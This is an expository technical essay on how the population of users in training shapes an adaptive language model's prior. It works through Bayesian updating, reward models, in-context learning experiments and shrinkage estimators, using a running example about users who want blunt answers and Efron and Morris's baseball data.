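# How the pretraining distribution of users limits what an adaptive model can learn about new ones

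## How an adaptive model learns about a new user

An adaptive language model changes its answers to suit the person using it, based on evidence such as earlier conversations, choices between answers or a description in the prompt. This evidence is usually limited, so the model fills the gaps with assumptions about what people tend to want. Those assumptions come from the training population, meaning the people, real or simulated, whose text, choices or ratings went into training. They help with most new users, because most new users resemble somebody in that population. When a user resembles hardly anybody in it, the same assumptions can make the model learn more slowly or reach the wrong conclusion. The problem is older than language models. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) traces it back through decades of statistics on pupils within schools and repeated measurements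 of the same person.

### Learning from the prompt

A large language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, called this in-context learning. The researchers typically gave GPT-3 10 to 100 worked examples, as many as its prompt could hold, followed by a new case to complete. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3's score rose from 81.5 with no examples to 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, did not change.

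Brown and colleagues described a language model's learning as two loops. In the outer loop, developers adjust the model's weights over a huge range of text. In the inner loop, the model reads a single prompt and infers what task to perform. GPT-3 acquired its inner loop as a by-product of learning to predict text, but developers can also aim for it directly through meta-training, which trains a model on many separate tasks so that it gets better at adapting to the next one.

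To personalise a model, researchers treat each user as a task. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a method for learning a user's tastes from a few choices, draws one user from the training set and puts a handful of that user's past choices into the prompt. The model then predicts another of the user's choices, which is not in the prompt, and the prediction error determines a small change to the weights. After many rounds with different users, the model has learned a general procedure for predicting a user's next choice from a few earlier ones.

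Singh and colleagues point out that *N* choices between two answers amount to *N* bits, enough to distinguish at most 2^*N* kinds of user. Ten choices distinguish at most 1,024 kinds, and any finer detail in the model's picture of the user has to come from training. The training objective averages over users, so common kinds of user dominate it. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that such averaging often neglects people with unusual needs. Their method gives extra weight to the users whose choices the model predicts worst.

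### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics gives exact names to the parts of this process. A prior is the weight a model gives to each possible kind of user before it has any evidence about this one. The likelihood is the probability that a user of a given kind would produce the evidence. The posterior is the set of weights after the evidence has come in, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

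P(kind | evidence) = P(kind) × P(evidence | kind) / P(evidence)

The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to one. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes prompts in the same terms: a type of task is drawn at random, with a fixed probability for each type, then a particular task of that type, and then the examples. A model given only the examples has to infer the task from them. Meta-training pushes a model towards this kind of inference, with the mix of training tasks as its prior.

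A user may want blunter answers than most people do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two answers to someone panicking about a presentation the next day, and such a user would choose differently between them from most people. The blunt answer tells the person to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm one first acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests a single practice run and some rest.

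Suppose that one user in ten is blunt and picks the blunter of two answers four times in five, while everyone else picks it one time in five. The probability that a new user is blunt and picks the blunter answer is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that a new user is not blunt and picks it is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If a new user picks the blunter answer, the posterior probability that they are blunt is therefore 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 percent. A blunt user is four times as likely as anyone else to make this choice, but blunt users are so outnumbered that a sensible model should still put the odds at more than two to one that this user is not blunt.

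If the prior for the blunt kind had been zero, the product would also have been zero after any number of choices. A prior's support is the set of users to which it gives some weight, and Bayes' rule never moves weight outside that set.

### From choices to rewards

The four-in-five figure was an assumption. In practice developers estimate such probabilities from pairwise preferences, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength, and the chance that an answer wins is its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength is written as e^*r*, where *r* is the answer's reward, the formula becomes

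P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. For the blunt users above, who choose the blunter answer four times in five, the gap is about 1.39. Predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every reward changes none of them, as Lambert notes.

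A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, *r*, for a prompt and an answer. Developers train it on many comparisons to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, using the loss −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). They then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

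The usual reward model has one *r* for everybody. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) compares this to assuming a single user whose preferences are the population's average. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) illustrates the drawback with a case where 60 percent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer careful caveats. A model that learns from their pooled ratings will be direct with everyone. No fixed policy can satisfy more than 60 percent of them on a given question, but a model that first learns which kind of answer the user prefers could satisfy them all.

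Barreto and colleagues propose labeling each comparison with an anonymous ID for the person who made it, so that the reward can depend on the user as well as on the answer. They distinguish between predicting further choices by people who supplied the training ratings and predicting the choices of people who supplied none. The second is much harder, because the model can predict a new person's choices only from what that person has in common with the raters.

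### Where a model meets people in training

A language model first learns about people in pretraining, by predicting how the books, articles and forum threads they wrote continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a forum discussion requires the model to simulate the participants, including their goals, writing styles and personalities. Many of those participants are blunt, but most were writing to other people, and how bluntly someone writes is weak evidence of how bluntly they would like an assistant to answer them.

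In the later stages of training, known as post-training, people rate the model's responses. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce this preference data for the most popular models, and asks whether the workers express their own values or follow their written instructions. Gârbacea notes that a few thousand people typically supply the ratings for models that billions use. Other language models now do some of the rating too, although Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

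Collecting many choices from each of many people is slow, so researchers simulate users with a language model. Singh and colleagues generated more than a million preferences this way and trained a model on them. It beat an unpersonalised model 87 percent of the time when simulated users judged, and 70 percent of the time when real people did. A model can evidently learn something about real users from simulated ones, but some of what it learns does not carry over.

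How much gets lost depends on the simulation. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of one assistant and varied only the simulated user that each copy trained with. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another had been trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing model did no better than the untrained original, winning 51 percent of comparisons, while the one trained with the more realistic simulator won 58 percent. Role-played users tend to be too cooperative and to write tidier messages than people do, so an assistant trained with them learns from a narrow range of users, however many conversations it has.

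### Three ways to adapt

After training, the most common way to adapt a model to a user is to put the user's examples or statements in the prompt with the question. They are added directly or drawn from stored notes on earlier sessions. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have a persistent memory of this kind. How the model uses those notes depends on weights that no longer change, and it can be hard to improve that use by changing the prompt. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) describes an attempt to learn a better instruction for adapting to users. One reading of its results is that the instruction added little to what the model already did with the raw examples.

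A second approach fits a few numbers for each user. Barreto and colleagues write a user's reward as a weighted sum of reward features, which are properties of an answer that the model learned from all the raters together. The features stay fixed for a new user, and a few dozen of that user's choices may be enough to estimate the weights. Cai and colleagues also use a weighted sum, but they learn a good starting point for the weights during meta-training and adjust the weights from there in a few steps for each new user.

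Developers can also update the model's weights on one person's data, usually by training only a small add-on called an adapter. This changes more of the model's behaviour than the other two methods can, but it needs far more data than most users supply. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists scarce data, overfitting to individual quirks and the need for more computing power among the practical limits of personalising through training.

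The training population affects all three methods. Frozen weights determine how the model interprets a prompt, per-user numbers can only combine features learned from the raters' choices, and an adapter trained on twenty examples is still close to where it started. With enough data from one person, weight updates could in principle move a model far from its starting assumptions, but hardly anyone provides that much.

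### Rare, extreme and absent users

Let *b* be how blunt a person wants answers to be, where 0 is the average of the training population and 1 is one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people differ) above it. The blunt user in the running example has *b* = 3. If *b* follows a bell curve, about one person in 740 wants answers at least this blunt. The model never observes *b* directly, but each choice or remark the user makes is a noisy sign of it.

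It is reasonable to want a blunt assistant. Research that *Mind the Style* (2026) reviews suggests that a direct tone can make a chatbot seem clearer and more efficient but somewhat less warm, and people may well differ over whether they prefer that. A preference for bluntness concerns how an assistant communicates, and *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) separates such preferences from those about the content of its answers. Two users could want the same facts and advice but differ by three standard deviations in how blunt they want the assistant to be.

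A new user can be unusual in three ways. A rare user is of a kind that makes up a small share of the training population. An extreme user is far from the population average on a trait that the model represents. An absent user has preferences outside the support of the prior. On a bell curve, the user at *b* = 3 is both rare and extreme, which is probably why people tend to confuse the two, but in other populations a user can be one without being the other.

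A user's distance from the average does not determine how rare they are. If nearly half of the training users are at *b* = −1, nearly half are at *b* = 1, and one in a hundred is at 0, the users at 0 are exactly average but rare. Yao and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a single model of a population made up of distinct groups can settle on an average person who does not exist. If instead a fifth of the users are at *b* = 2 and the rest are at −0.5, the average is still 0 and the standard deviation is still 1. The blunt users at *b* = 2 are two standard deviations from the average, but they are not rare, because they make up a fifth of the population.

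A user can also be absent from the prior without having an extreme value of *b*. Suppose each training user wanted the same degree of bluntness on every subject, and a new user wants harsh comments on their code and gentle ones about their health. This person's average over subjects may be exactly 0, but if the prior contains only users who each want the same bluntness on every subject, no value of *b* describes them. Conversely, a bell-shaped prior gives some weight to every value of *b*, so the user at *b* = 3 is within its support, but they would be absent if the prior stopped at 2.5.

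When Brown and colleagues introduced in-context learning, they left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it saw in training. A model that can only recognise kinds of users from its training needs more evidence to identify a rare kind, and it can't learn about a kind that was absent. A model that can also learn something new might be able to learn about both. Which of these users can a model learn about, and how much evidence does it need?

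## Why training on many users gives a model a prior over new ones

How much evidence a model needs about a new user depends on the prior it starts with. Nobody programs that prior in. It is a by-product of training, and the argument for why it appears has four premises:

1. Each training sequence comes from one user, and the users come from some population.
2. Training minimises the expected log loss on the next item in a sequence.
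3. The model is flexible enough, and training goes on long enough, for the loss to get close to its minimum.
4. A new user's history resembles histories in the training data.

If all four conditions hold, the model will predict a new user's next choice much like a Bayesian statistician who knows the exact make-up of the training population. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) gives a short derivation for meta-trained models in general.

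### The best predictor averages over kinds of user

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half and 3 bits if it was one in eight. The losses on successive items add up to the loss on the whole history, because the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its items.

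Let P(*u*) be the share of training sequences that come from users of kind *u*, let P(*h* | *u*) be the probability that such a user produces the history *h*, and let Q(*h*) be the probability that the model gives to *h*. The expected loss is

Σᵤ P(*u*) Σₕ P(*h* | *u*) × (−log Q(*h*))

Nobody tells the model which kind of user it is dealing with, so Q(*h*) is the same for all of them and the sum over users can come first. Writing P(*h*) for Σᵤ P(*u*) P(*h* | *u*), the overall probability of a history in training, turns the expected loss into −Σₕ P(*h*) log Q(*h*). This splits into two parts:

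−Σₕ P(*h*) log P(*h*) + Σₕ P(*h*) log (P(*h*) / Q(*h*))

The first part is the entropy of the histories, which measures how unpredictable people are. No model can reduce it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), the average extra loss from predicting with Q when histories follow P. It is zero if Q and P are identical and positive otherwise, so the best predictor is P itself.

Since P(*h*) mixes all kinds of user in their training proportions, it may sound like a prediction for the average person. But a model can match it only by adapting. By Bayes' rule, a model that matches P on whole histories must predict each next item as

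P(next | history) = Σᵤ P(*u* | history) × P(next | *u*, history)

The prediction is an average of the predictions for each kind of user, weighted by the posterior probability of that kind. The user's history changes the posterior, so the prediction changes even though the network's parameters stay fixed.

In the running example, where one user in ten is blunt, the best prediction before any evidence is that a new user will pick the blunter answer with probability 26 percent. After the user picks it once, the best prediction rises to 38 percent. A model that still predicted 26 percent would lose an extra 0.05 bits on the next choice, on average. A model that treated the user as certainly blunt and predicted 80 percent would lose an extra 0.59 bits, about eleven times as much. Predicting 80 percent would be exactly right for a blunt user, but it does badly in training because more than two-thirds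 of the people who pick the blunter answer once are not blunt.

### Networks that match the exact answer

The derivation applies to the minimum of the loss, which a real network might never reach. Researchers have checked whether networks reach it, using problems simple enough to calculate the exact Bayesian answer.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates a memory, to predict the tosses of coins with different biases. If all biases are equally likely, the exact probability that the next toss is heads, after *t* tosses with *n* heads, is (*n* + 1) / (*t* + 2). An exact predictor needs to remember only *n* and *t*, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads should leave it in the same state. When the researchers plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of counts.

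A year later, several of the same researchers tested the claim on a wider range of tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020). They used ten prediction tasks and four in which an agent chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payouts. Each sequence had 20 steps, and hidden quantities such as a coin's bias changed from one sequence to the next, much as tastes differ between users. The researchers trained ten networks per task and compared them with the exact solution, using the summed Kullback-Leibler divergence for predictions and the difference in rewards for choices. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the exact solution. Separate training runs started out differently but converged on it. Networks with too little memory for the task could not perform optimally, as we would expect from premise 3.

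Current language models are transformers, which can use the whole prompt directly instead of compressing it into a running memory. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on mixtures of mathematical functions. In one experiment, each function was a weighted sum of ten inputs, with the weights hidden from the model. The first weight was 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the other nine followed a bell curve. This resembles a population of two groups who differ sharply on one trait and vary individually on nine more.

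The training loss here was squared error, for which the best prediction is the average of the possible answers weighted by their posterior probabilities. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of this average for any number of examples. The hidden weights implied by its answers were also nearly identical to those of the exact solution. The exact solution identifies the family and estimates the weights at the same time, since each new example changes how probable each family is and sharpens the estimate within it.

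Another of their experiments used waves built from ten frequencies and varied the training mix. When every training function could contain all ten, the trained transformer showed no preference among them. In the other version, the functions came from ten families. The first family allowed only the lowest frequency and each later one allowed one more, so low frequencies were more common in training. The transformer then preferred low frequencies when several functions fitted its examples. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the question about users, because the transformer acquired a bias from the proportions in its training data. Panwar and colleagues also found that transformers trained on varied enough families could depart from the Bayesian answer and handle new families, which a later section discusses.

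*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses experiments by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, who compare small transformers with exact posteriors in controlled tests they call Bayesian wind tunnels.

### From meta-training to ordinary text

All these networks trained on sequences that looked like the tests. A language model mostly trains on documents, and few documents are lists of examples with answers. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reason such a model might still learn from examples. The paper assumes that a hidden concept runs through each document. In a short biography, for example, a nationality and then an occupation tend to follow a name. To predict the next word well, the model must infer the concept from the text so far. A prompt that pairs names with nationalities leads the model to make the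 same inference.

Their theorem makes three strong assumptions: documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (random processes that move between unseen states and emit a word at each), the language model fits this mixture perfectly, and the concept behind the prompt is one of those in the mixture. Prompts still differ from the training text, because a biography never jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's best guess nevertheless becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples destroy.

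To test the idea, the researchers generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts in equal proportions. Transformers and recurrent networks trained on these documents both learned from examples in the prompt, and did better when the examples were longer or more numerous. When the training text contained only one concept, extra examples made no difference. They also made no difference after training on random sequences that included every possible transition, so the networks needed the mixture of concepts and not just variety. Networks trained on the mixture still failed on prompts from five new concepts, a result relevant to users of a kind absent from the training data.

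Some results fit the theory less well. A 12-layer transformer and a 16-layer one reached the same loss on held-out text, but the larger one answered 85 percent of prompts correctly and the smaller one 81 percent. Evidently, two models can be equally close to the minimum loss on training-like text and still differ on prompts. Rearranging the same four examples also changed accuracy in Xie and colleagues' experiments by 10 to 40 percentage points, although the order carried no information about the concept.

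### How well the premises hold for real users

Methods such as that of Singh and colleagues satisfy premise 1 by construction, because they draw one user at a time and train on that person's choices. Web text doesn't satisfy it, because a forum thread contains many writers and one prolific writer's work may be scattered over thousands of documents. The derivation still holds for web text, in the sense that the best predictor is the distribution of the training sequences, but the hidden variable no longer represents a single user. In Xie and colleagues' account it belongs to a document, so it could combine topic, genre and tone with the writer's character. A language model's prior over users is then at best indirect, and it reflects the amount of blunt text rather than the number of blunt people. A few prolific writers can therefore influence it more than many people who write little.

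A theorem of Bruno de Finetti makes the premise a little easier to satisfy. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items doesn't change its probability. De Finetti showed that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden quantity and then drawn each item independently given that quantity. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses this result to justify a prior over tasks, and stresses that exchangeability is an assumption about the data, not the network. Ten separate choices between pairs of answers may be nearly exchangeable, but the messages in a conversation are not, because people react to what they have just read.

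Exchangeability is convenient, but the derivation does not require it, since the formula for the next item lets each user's behaviour depend on the history. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, also allow each item to depend on everything before it, and they consider training on a limited number of tasks. Under their assumptions, an upper bound on the gap between performance in training and on new tasks is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training tasks. If each task is a user, halving that bound takes four times as many users.

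Azizian and Hasan also find that when the training distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme tasks are fairly common in it, the model identifies the right task more reliably, especially if new tasks differ from the training ones, but generalises less well when training data are scarce. For user populations, this would suggest that including more extreme people helps with unusual newcomers but requires a larger training set. Applying the result to people is an extrapolation, because they tested their predictions on numerical tasks such as random processes.

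Premise 2 is accurate for language-model pretraining, and the standard reward model also minimises a log loss on people's choices. A model trained with a different loss still averages over the posterior but outputs a different summary of it, such as the mean in Panwar and colleagues' experiments. Further training that rewards whole answers can shift the prior itself, as a later section describes.

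A new user's history may also differ from those in training, contrary to premise 4. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on a model's error that contains an extra term for this case. The term depends on the Wasserstein distance between the training tasks and the new ones, which is roughly the least average distance needed to move the first collection onto the second. A larger distance allows a larger error but does not guarantee one. Some differences do little harm. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on 20 steps, and in the examples they plotted, the networks still matched the exact solution at 30 steps.

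The derivation also implies that a model can have a nearly optimal average loss and still make predictions about rare users that are far from the Bayesian ones. The loss weights each training history by how often it occurs, so if a history turns up once in a million sequences, the model can predict badly after it and barely raise the loss.

### A test that language models fail

In the small experiments, the researchers knew the exact posterior. They don't know it for a large language model, but they can check whether the model's predictions are consistent with one another. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property, which any exact Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data must have. Under this property, a model's present prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after sampling further data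 from itself and adding that data to its context.

In the running example, after one blunter choice, the best prediction is a 38 percent chance that the next choice is also blunter. Suppose the model simulates that second choice. With probability 38 percent the simulated choice is blunter, and the predicted chance of a blunter third choice rises to 58 percent. With probability 62 percent it is gentler, and the predicted chance falls to 26 percent. The average of these two predictions, weighted by their probabilities, must still be 38 percent because a simulated choice is not evidence about the user.

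Falck and colleagues had six language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, continue sequences of random data many times, and compared the continuations with those of a proper Bayesian model. After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often did not. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. With numbers from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words about patients with a symptom and a disease. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than it should have as they saw more tosses. The researchers concluded that these results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

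The conclusion seems right for exact Bayesian updating. The researchers point out that a general-purpose model can only approximate it, and that even a small chance of error at each step becomes large over a long continuation, which is why they kept the continuations short. The models are also several generations old, and the tasks were deliberately artificial. But the structure of transformers gives reason to expect newer models to fail as well. A transformer encodes the position of each word, so the same examples in a different order can produce a different answer. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) calls this dependence a clear violation of exchangeability and addresses it by running the model on the examples in several orders, which takes extra computation.

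Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the negative result but ask how much the violations increase prediction loss. Training penalises a model for poor predictions, not for inconsistency as such. The model's extra loss compared with a Bayesian predictor is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions, summed over the steps. They measured this loss in two versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. After 256 random zeros and ones, the extra loss on the next symbol was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger one, with a slight adjustment to keep every symbol's probability away from zero.

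They also traced the order effects to position information. Small transformers trained without it gave the same prediction for every order, to within rounding error. When the models had position information, order mattered, but even the worst order sampled raised the loss by less than 0.01 bits per symbol.

These penalties are tiny, but 256 observations are far more than most users supply. On a harder task, predicting the next number in a series of noisy pairs, the smaller model's extra loss was 0.77 bits after 4 pairs and 0.13 after 100. The approximation was worst with the amount of evidence that an assistant typically has about a new user. Even then, the model was closer to the Bayesian answer than to a single best-fitting line, which ignores uncertainty about the line. The researchers also chose generic priors for the Bayesian predictors, so the results show that the models update in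 a roughly Bayesian way, but not whether their starting point reflects any population of people.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to recover the starting point from behaviour. If all *n* examples in a prompt are alike, and *p*ᵤ is the probability of such an example under task *u*, an ideal Bayesian model gives the next one the probability

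Σᵤ P(*u*) *p*ᵤ^(*n*+1) / Σᵤ P(*u*) *p*ᵤ^*n*

For the running example, this gives 38 percent after one blunter choice and 79 percent after five. Arora and colleagues instead recorded how a model's predictions improved as examples were added, then looked for the prior that best explained the curve. They first did this with small transformers trained on five equally common concepts of the kind Xie and colleagues used. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as expected. When fitted to the first 5 percent of each curve, the formula also predicted the rest better than three rival formulas with no Bayesian motivation.

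On seven real language models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula lost its advantage. Its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.164 and 0.168 for the other two alternatives. Arora and colleagues conclude only that the behaviour of real models is compatible with Bayesian learning.

### What the word "prior" describes

A network can predict like a Bayesian without containing a list of user types and their probabilities. The networks of Mikulik and colleagues probably stored details, such as the order of coin tosses, that the exact Bayesian solution would discard. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* also warns against inferring from good predictions that training is itself a form of Bayesian updating over the network's weights.

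A model's internal activity may still correspond to the evidence that a Bayesian would keep. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen two prompts with different counts of zeros and ones, and copied a small part of the internal activity from the first prompt into the second. This moved the second prompt's prediction more than 80 percent of the way to the first's, while copying random parts of similar size had almost no effect. The model was therefore using a running tally to make its predictions, at least for zeros and ones.

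A model's "prior" over users is best read as a description of its behaviour. The description is exact, or very nearly so, when researchers choose the population of users and train a sufficiently capable network on it. Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for a model trained on web text, because nobody knows what mix of people the text represents. If such a model has a strong prior against blunt users, it takes more evidence to make the model treat someone as blunt than as typical. Researchers can measure this difference without knowing the mechanism behind it.

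## What rare and extreme users pay in extra evidence

How much extra evidence an unusual user must supply depends on whether they are rare or extreme. For a rare user, the extra evidence needed rises slowly with rarity. A kind of user 100,000 times rarer than another may need to make only about six times as many choices. For an extreme user in a bell-shaped population, the extra evidence needed rises in proportion to their distance from the average. Some training methods put unusual users at a further disadvantage.

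### The cost of being rare

Suppose a population contains two kinds of user, who repeatedly choose between options A and B. Minority users pick A two times in three, and majority users pick it one time in three. Each A then doubles the odds that the user belongs to the minority, and each B halves them. An A and a B cancel out, so the total change in the odds depends only on how many more As than Bs the user has picked.

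If the minority makes up 10 percent of users, the odds that a new user belongs to it start at 1 to 9. Three more As than Bs bring the odds to 8 to 9, just short of even, and four more bring them to 16 to 9. A minority user picks two As for every B, so their lead in As grows by one every three choices on average.

Logarithms give the general rule, because they turn the doubling and halving into adding and subtracting. Each A adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the log odds and each B subtracts the same amount. A minority user's choice therefore adds (2/3 × 0.693) − (1/3 × 0.693) = 0.231 on average. If the minority's share of the population is *p*, the number of choices needed to reach even odds is about

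ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / 0.231

This gives 9.5 choices for a minority of 10 percent, 20 for 1 percent and 60 for one user in a million. Making a rare kind ten times rarer adds only about ten choices. The formula has no finite value at *p* = 0, where the prior gives the user's kind no weight.

Luck matters a good deal at these numbers. Suppose 1,000 users, 100 of them in the minority, have each made ten choices. A model with the correct prior will favour the minority explanation for anyone who picked A at least seven times. On average, that includes 56 of the 100 minority users and 18 of the 900 majority users. A model that started from even odds would need only six As, so it would recognise 79 minority users but mistake 69 majority users for minority ones. The correct prior therefore avoids 51 mistakes about majority users but misses 23 more minority users.

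A user's rarity often matters less than how much each choice reveals. In the running example, where the two rates are 80 and 20 percent, a blunt user in a 10 percent minority has to make about three choices before the odds that they are blunt are even. If the rates were 55 and 45 percent, the same user would have to make about 110.

### The cost of being extreme

Bluntness probably varies by degree, so it may be more realistic to estimate a user's *b* than to sort users into two kinds. Suppose *b* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each signal from a user equals their *b* plus random noise with variance 4. After *n* signals, the best estimate is

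estimate = *n* / (*n* + 4) × (average of the signals)

The 4 is the noise variance divided by the population variance. Noisier signals or a more uniform population would make it larger. The pull toward the population average is called shrinkage. The signals average out to the user's true *b*, so the expected gap between the estimate and the truth is

expected gap = 4 / (*n* + 4) × (distance from the population average)

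The expected gap shrinks by the same proportion for everyone. Four signals halve it, and twelve reduce it to a quarter. But users who start with a larger gap need more signals to bring it down to the same size. After 4 signals, a user at *b* = 0.5 has an expected gap of 0.25, while a user at *b* = 3 still has a gap of 1.5 and needs 44 signals in total to reach 0.25.

The estimate is still right given the evidence. Among people whose first four signals average 3, few really have a *b* of 3, because people at 1 or 2 are much more common and some of them happened to send unusually blunt signals. The average *b* in this group is 1.5, which is what the formula gives.

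After four signals, shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average for users within 1.73 standard deviations of the population mean, or about 92 percent of users, and less accurate for the other 8 percent. A model that used the average of the signals as its estimate would have an expected squared error of 1 for every user. With shrinkage, the expected squared error is (1 + *b*²) / 4, which is 0.25 for a user at the population mean, 2.5 for the user at *b* = 3, and 0.5 on average across the population.

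The user at *b* = 3 is also rare, but the model needs 44 signals mainly because it has to rule out users at 2 or 2.5, who send similar signals and are far more common on a bell curve. If an equally small share of users, one in 740, were at exactly 3 and everybody else were at exactly 0, about 8 typical signals would bring the estimate within 0.25 of the truth. An extreme user is thus harder to learn about when more moderate users fill the range between them and the average than when they belong to a small, distinct group.

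### Roberto Clemente's batting average

Efron and Morris (1975) describe a well-known test of shrinkage in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. They used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. A batting average is the share of at bats in which a player gets a hit. They included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme player to be hard for their method to predict.

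Stein's estimator uses the shrinkage formula but estimates the amount of shrinkage from the spread of the group. The 18 early averages differed only slightly more than they would from luck alone, so the estimator moved each player's average 79 percent of the way toward the group average. This cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale where luck has a variance of about 1. The shrunken prediction was more accurate than the player's own early average for 15 of the 18 players.

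Clemente was one of the other three. He hit .400 in his first 45 at bats and .346 over the rest of the season, for which the estimator had predicted .290. His early average was .054 too high and the prediction was .056 too low, so shrinkage replaced an overestimate with an underestimate of about the same size. Efron and Morris note that his record in other years already showed he was exceptional, but the estimator used only the 45 at bats.

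Their remedy, the limited-translation estimator, caps the distance that shrinkage can move any one player. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, write the rule for a bell-shaped population with mean 0 and variance *A*, where *x* is the observation and its noise has variance 1:

- if |*x*| is at most *k*(*A* + 1), the estimate is *A* / (*A* + 1) × *x*, which is ordinary shrinkage
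- if |*x*| is larger, the estimate is *x* moved toward 0 by exactly *k*

In the baseball data, Stein's estimator had moved Clemente by 1.56 standard deviations of the noise. Capping the move at 0.68 changed his prediction to .351, only .005 from the truth, while a looser cap gave .334. In theory, the tighter cap lowers the largest expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, where a player's own early average has an error of 1, and keeps 80 percent of the estimator's reduction in total squared error.

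The cap made some predictions worse. Thurman Munson, who started the season at .178 and then hit .316, already had the largest error of the 18 players under Stein's estimator, which predicted .244. The tighter cap increased that error by keeping his prediction closer to his bad start, at .218. Over all the players, the looser cap reduced the total error to about 4.5, while the tighter one raised it to about 5.8. A cap helps when a surprising record reflects how unusual the person is, as Clemente's did, but hurts when the record is mostly luck.

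Koenker and Gu warn that methods with good average results "may also fail spectacularly for some subpopulations or individuals". They trace the cap to Hodges and Lehmann, who proposed in 1952 to minimise the average error only among rules that keep everybody's expected error below a fixed limit. Hodges and Lehmann showed that this is equivalent to partly distrusting the prior, by assuming that a small share of cases come from whichever other population would be worst. The limited-translation rule is a simple approximation to the resulting estimator.

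A different prior can have much the same effect. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, call the difficulty the "Clemente problem" and attribute it partly to the bell curve, which moves everyone toward the average by the same proportion. They use priors with heavier tails, which give exceptional players a higher prior probability, rather than a wider bell curve, which would reduce shrinkage for ordinary players too. A double exponential prior, which falls off more slowly than a bell curve, limits the shrinkage much as a cap does. With a Cauchy prior, whose tails are heavier still, the shrinkage fades away as the evidence moves further from the average. Sensible versions of these priors gave smaller squared errors on the baseball data than Stein's estimator.

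The table shows how many signals it takes under these rules to reduce the expected gap to 0.25 in the bluntness example. It uses the cap of 0.68 and a double exponential prior with the same variance as the bell curve.

| User's distance from the average | Bell curve | Bell curve with cap | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 26 | 23 |
| 3 | 44 | 30 | 23 |
| 4 | 60 | 30 | 23 |
| 6 | 92 | 30 | 23 |

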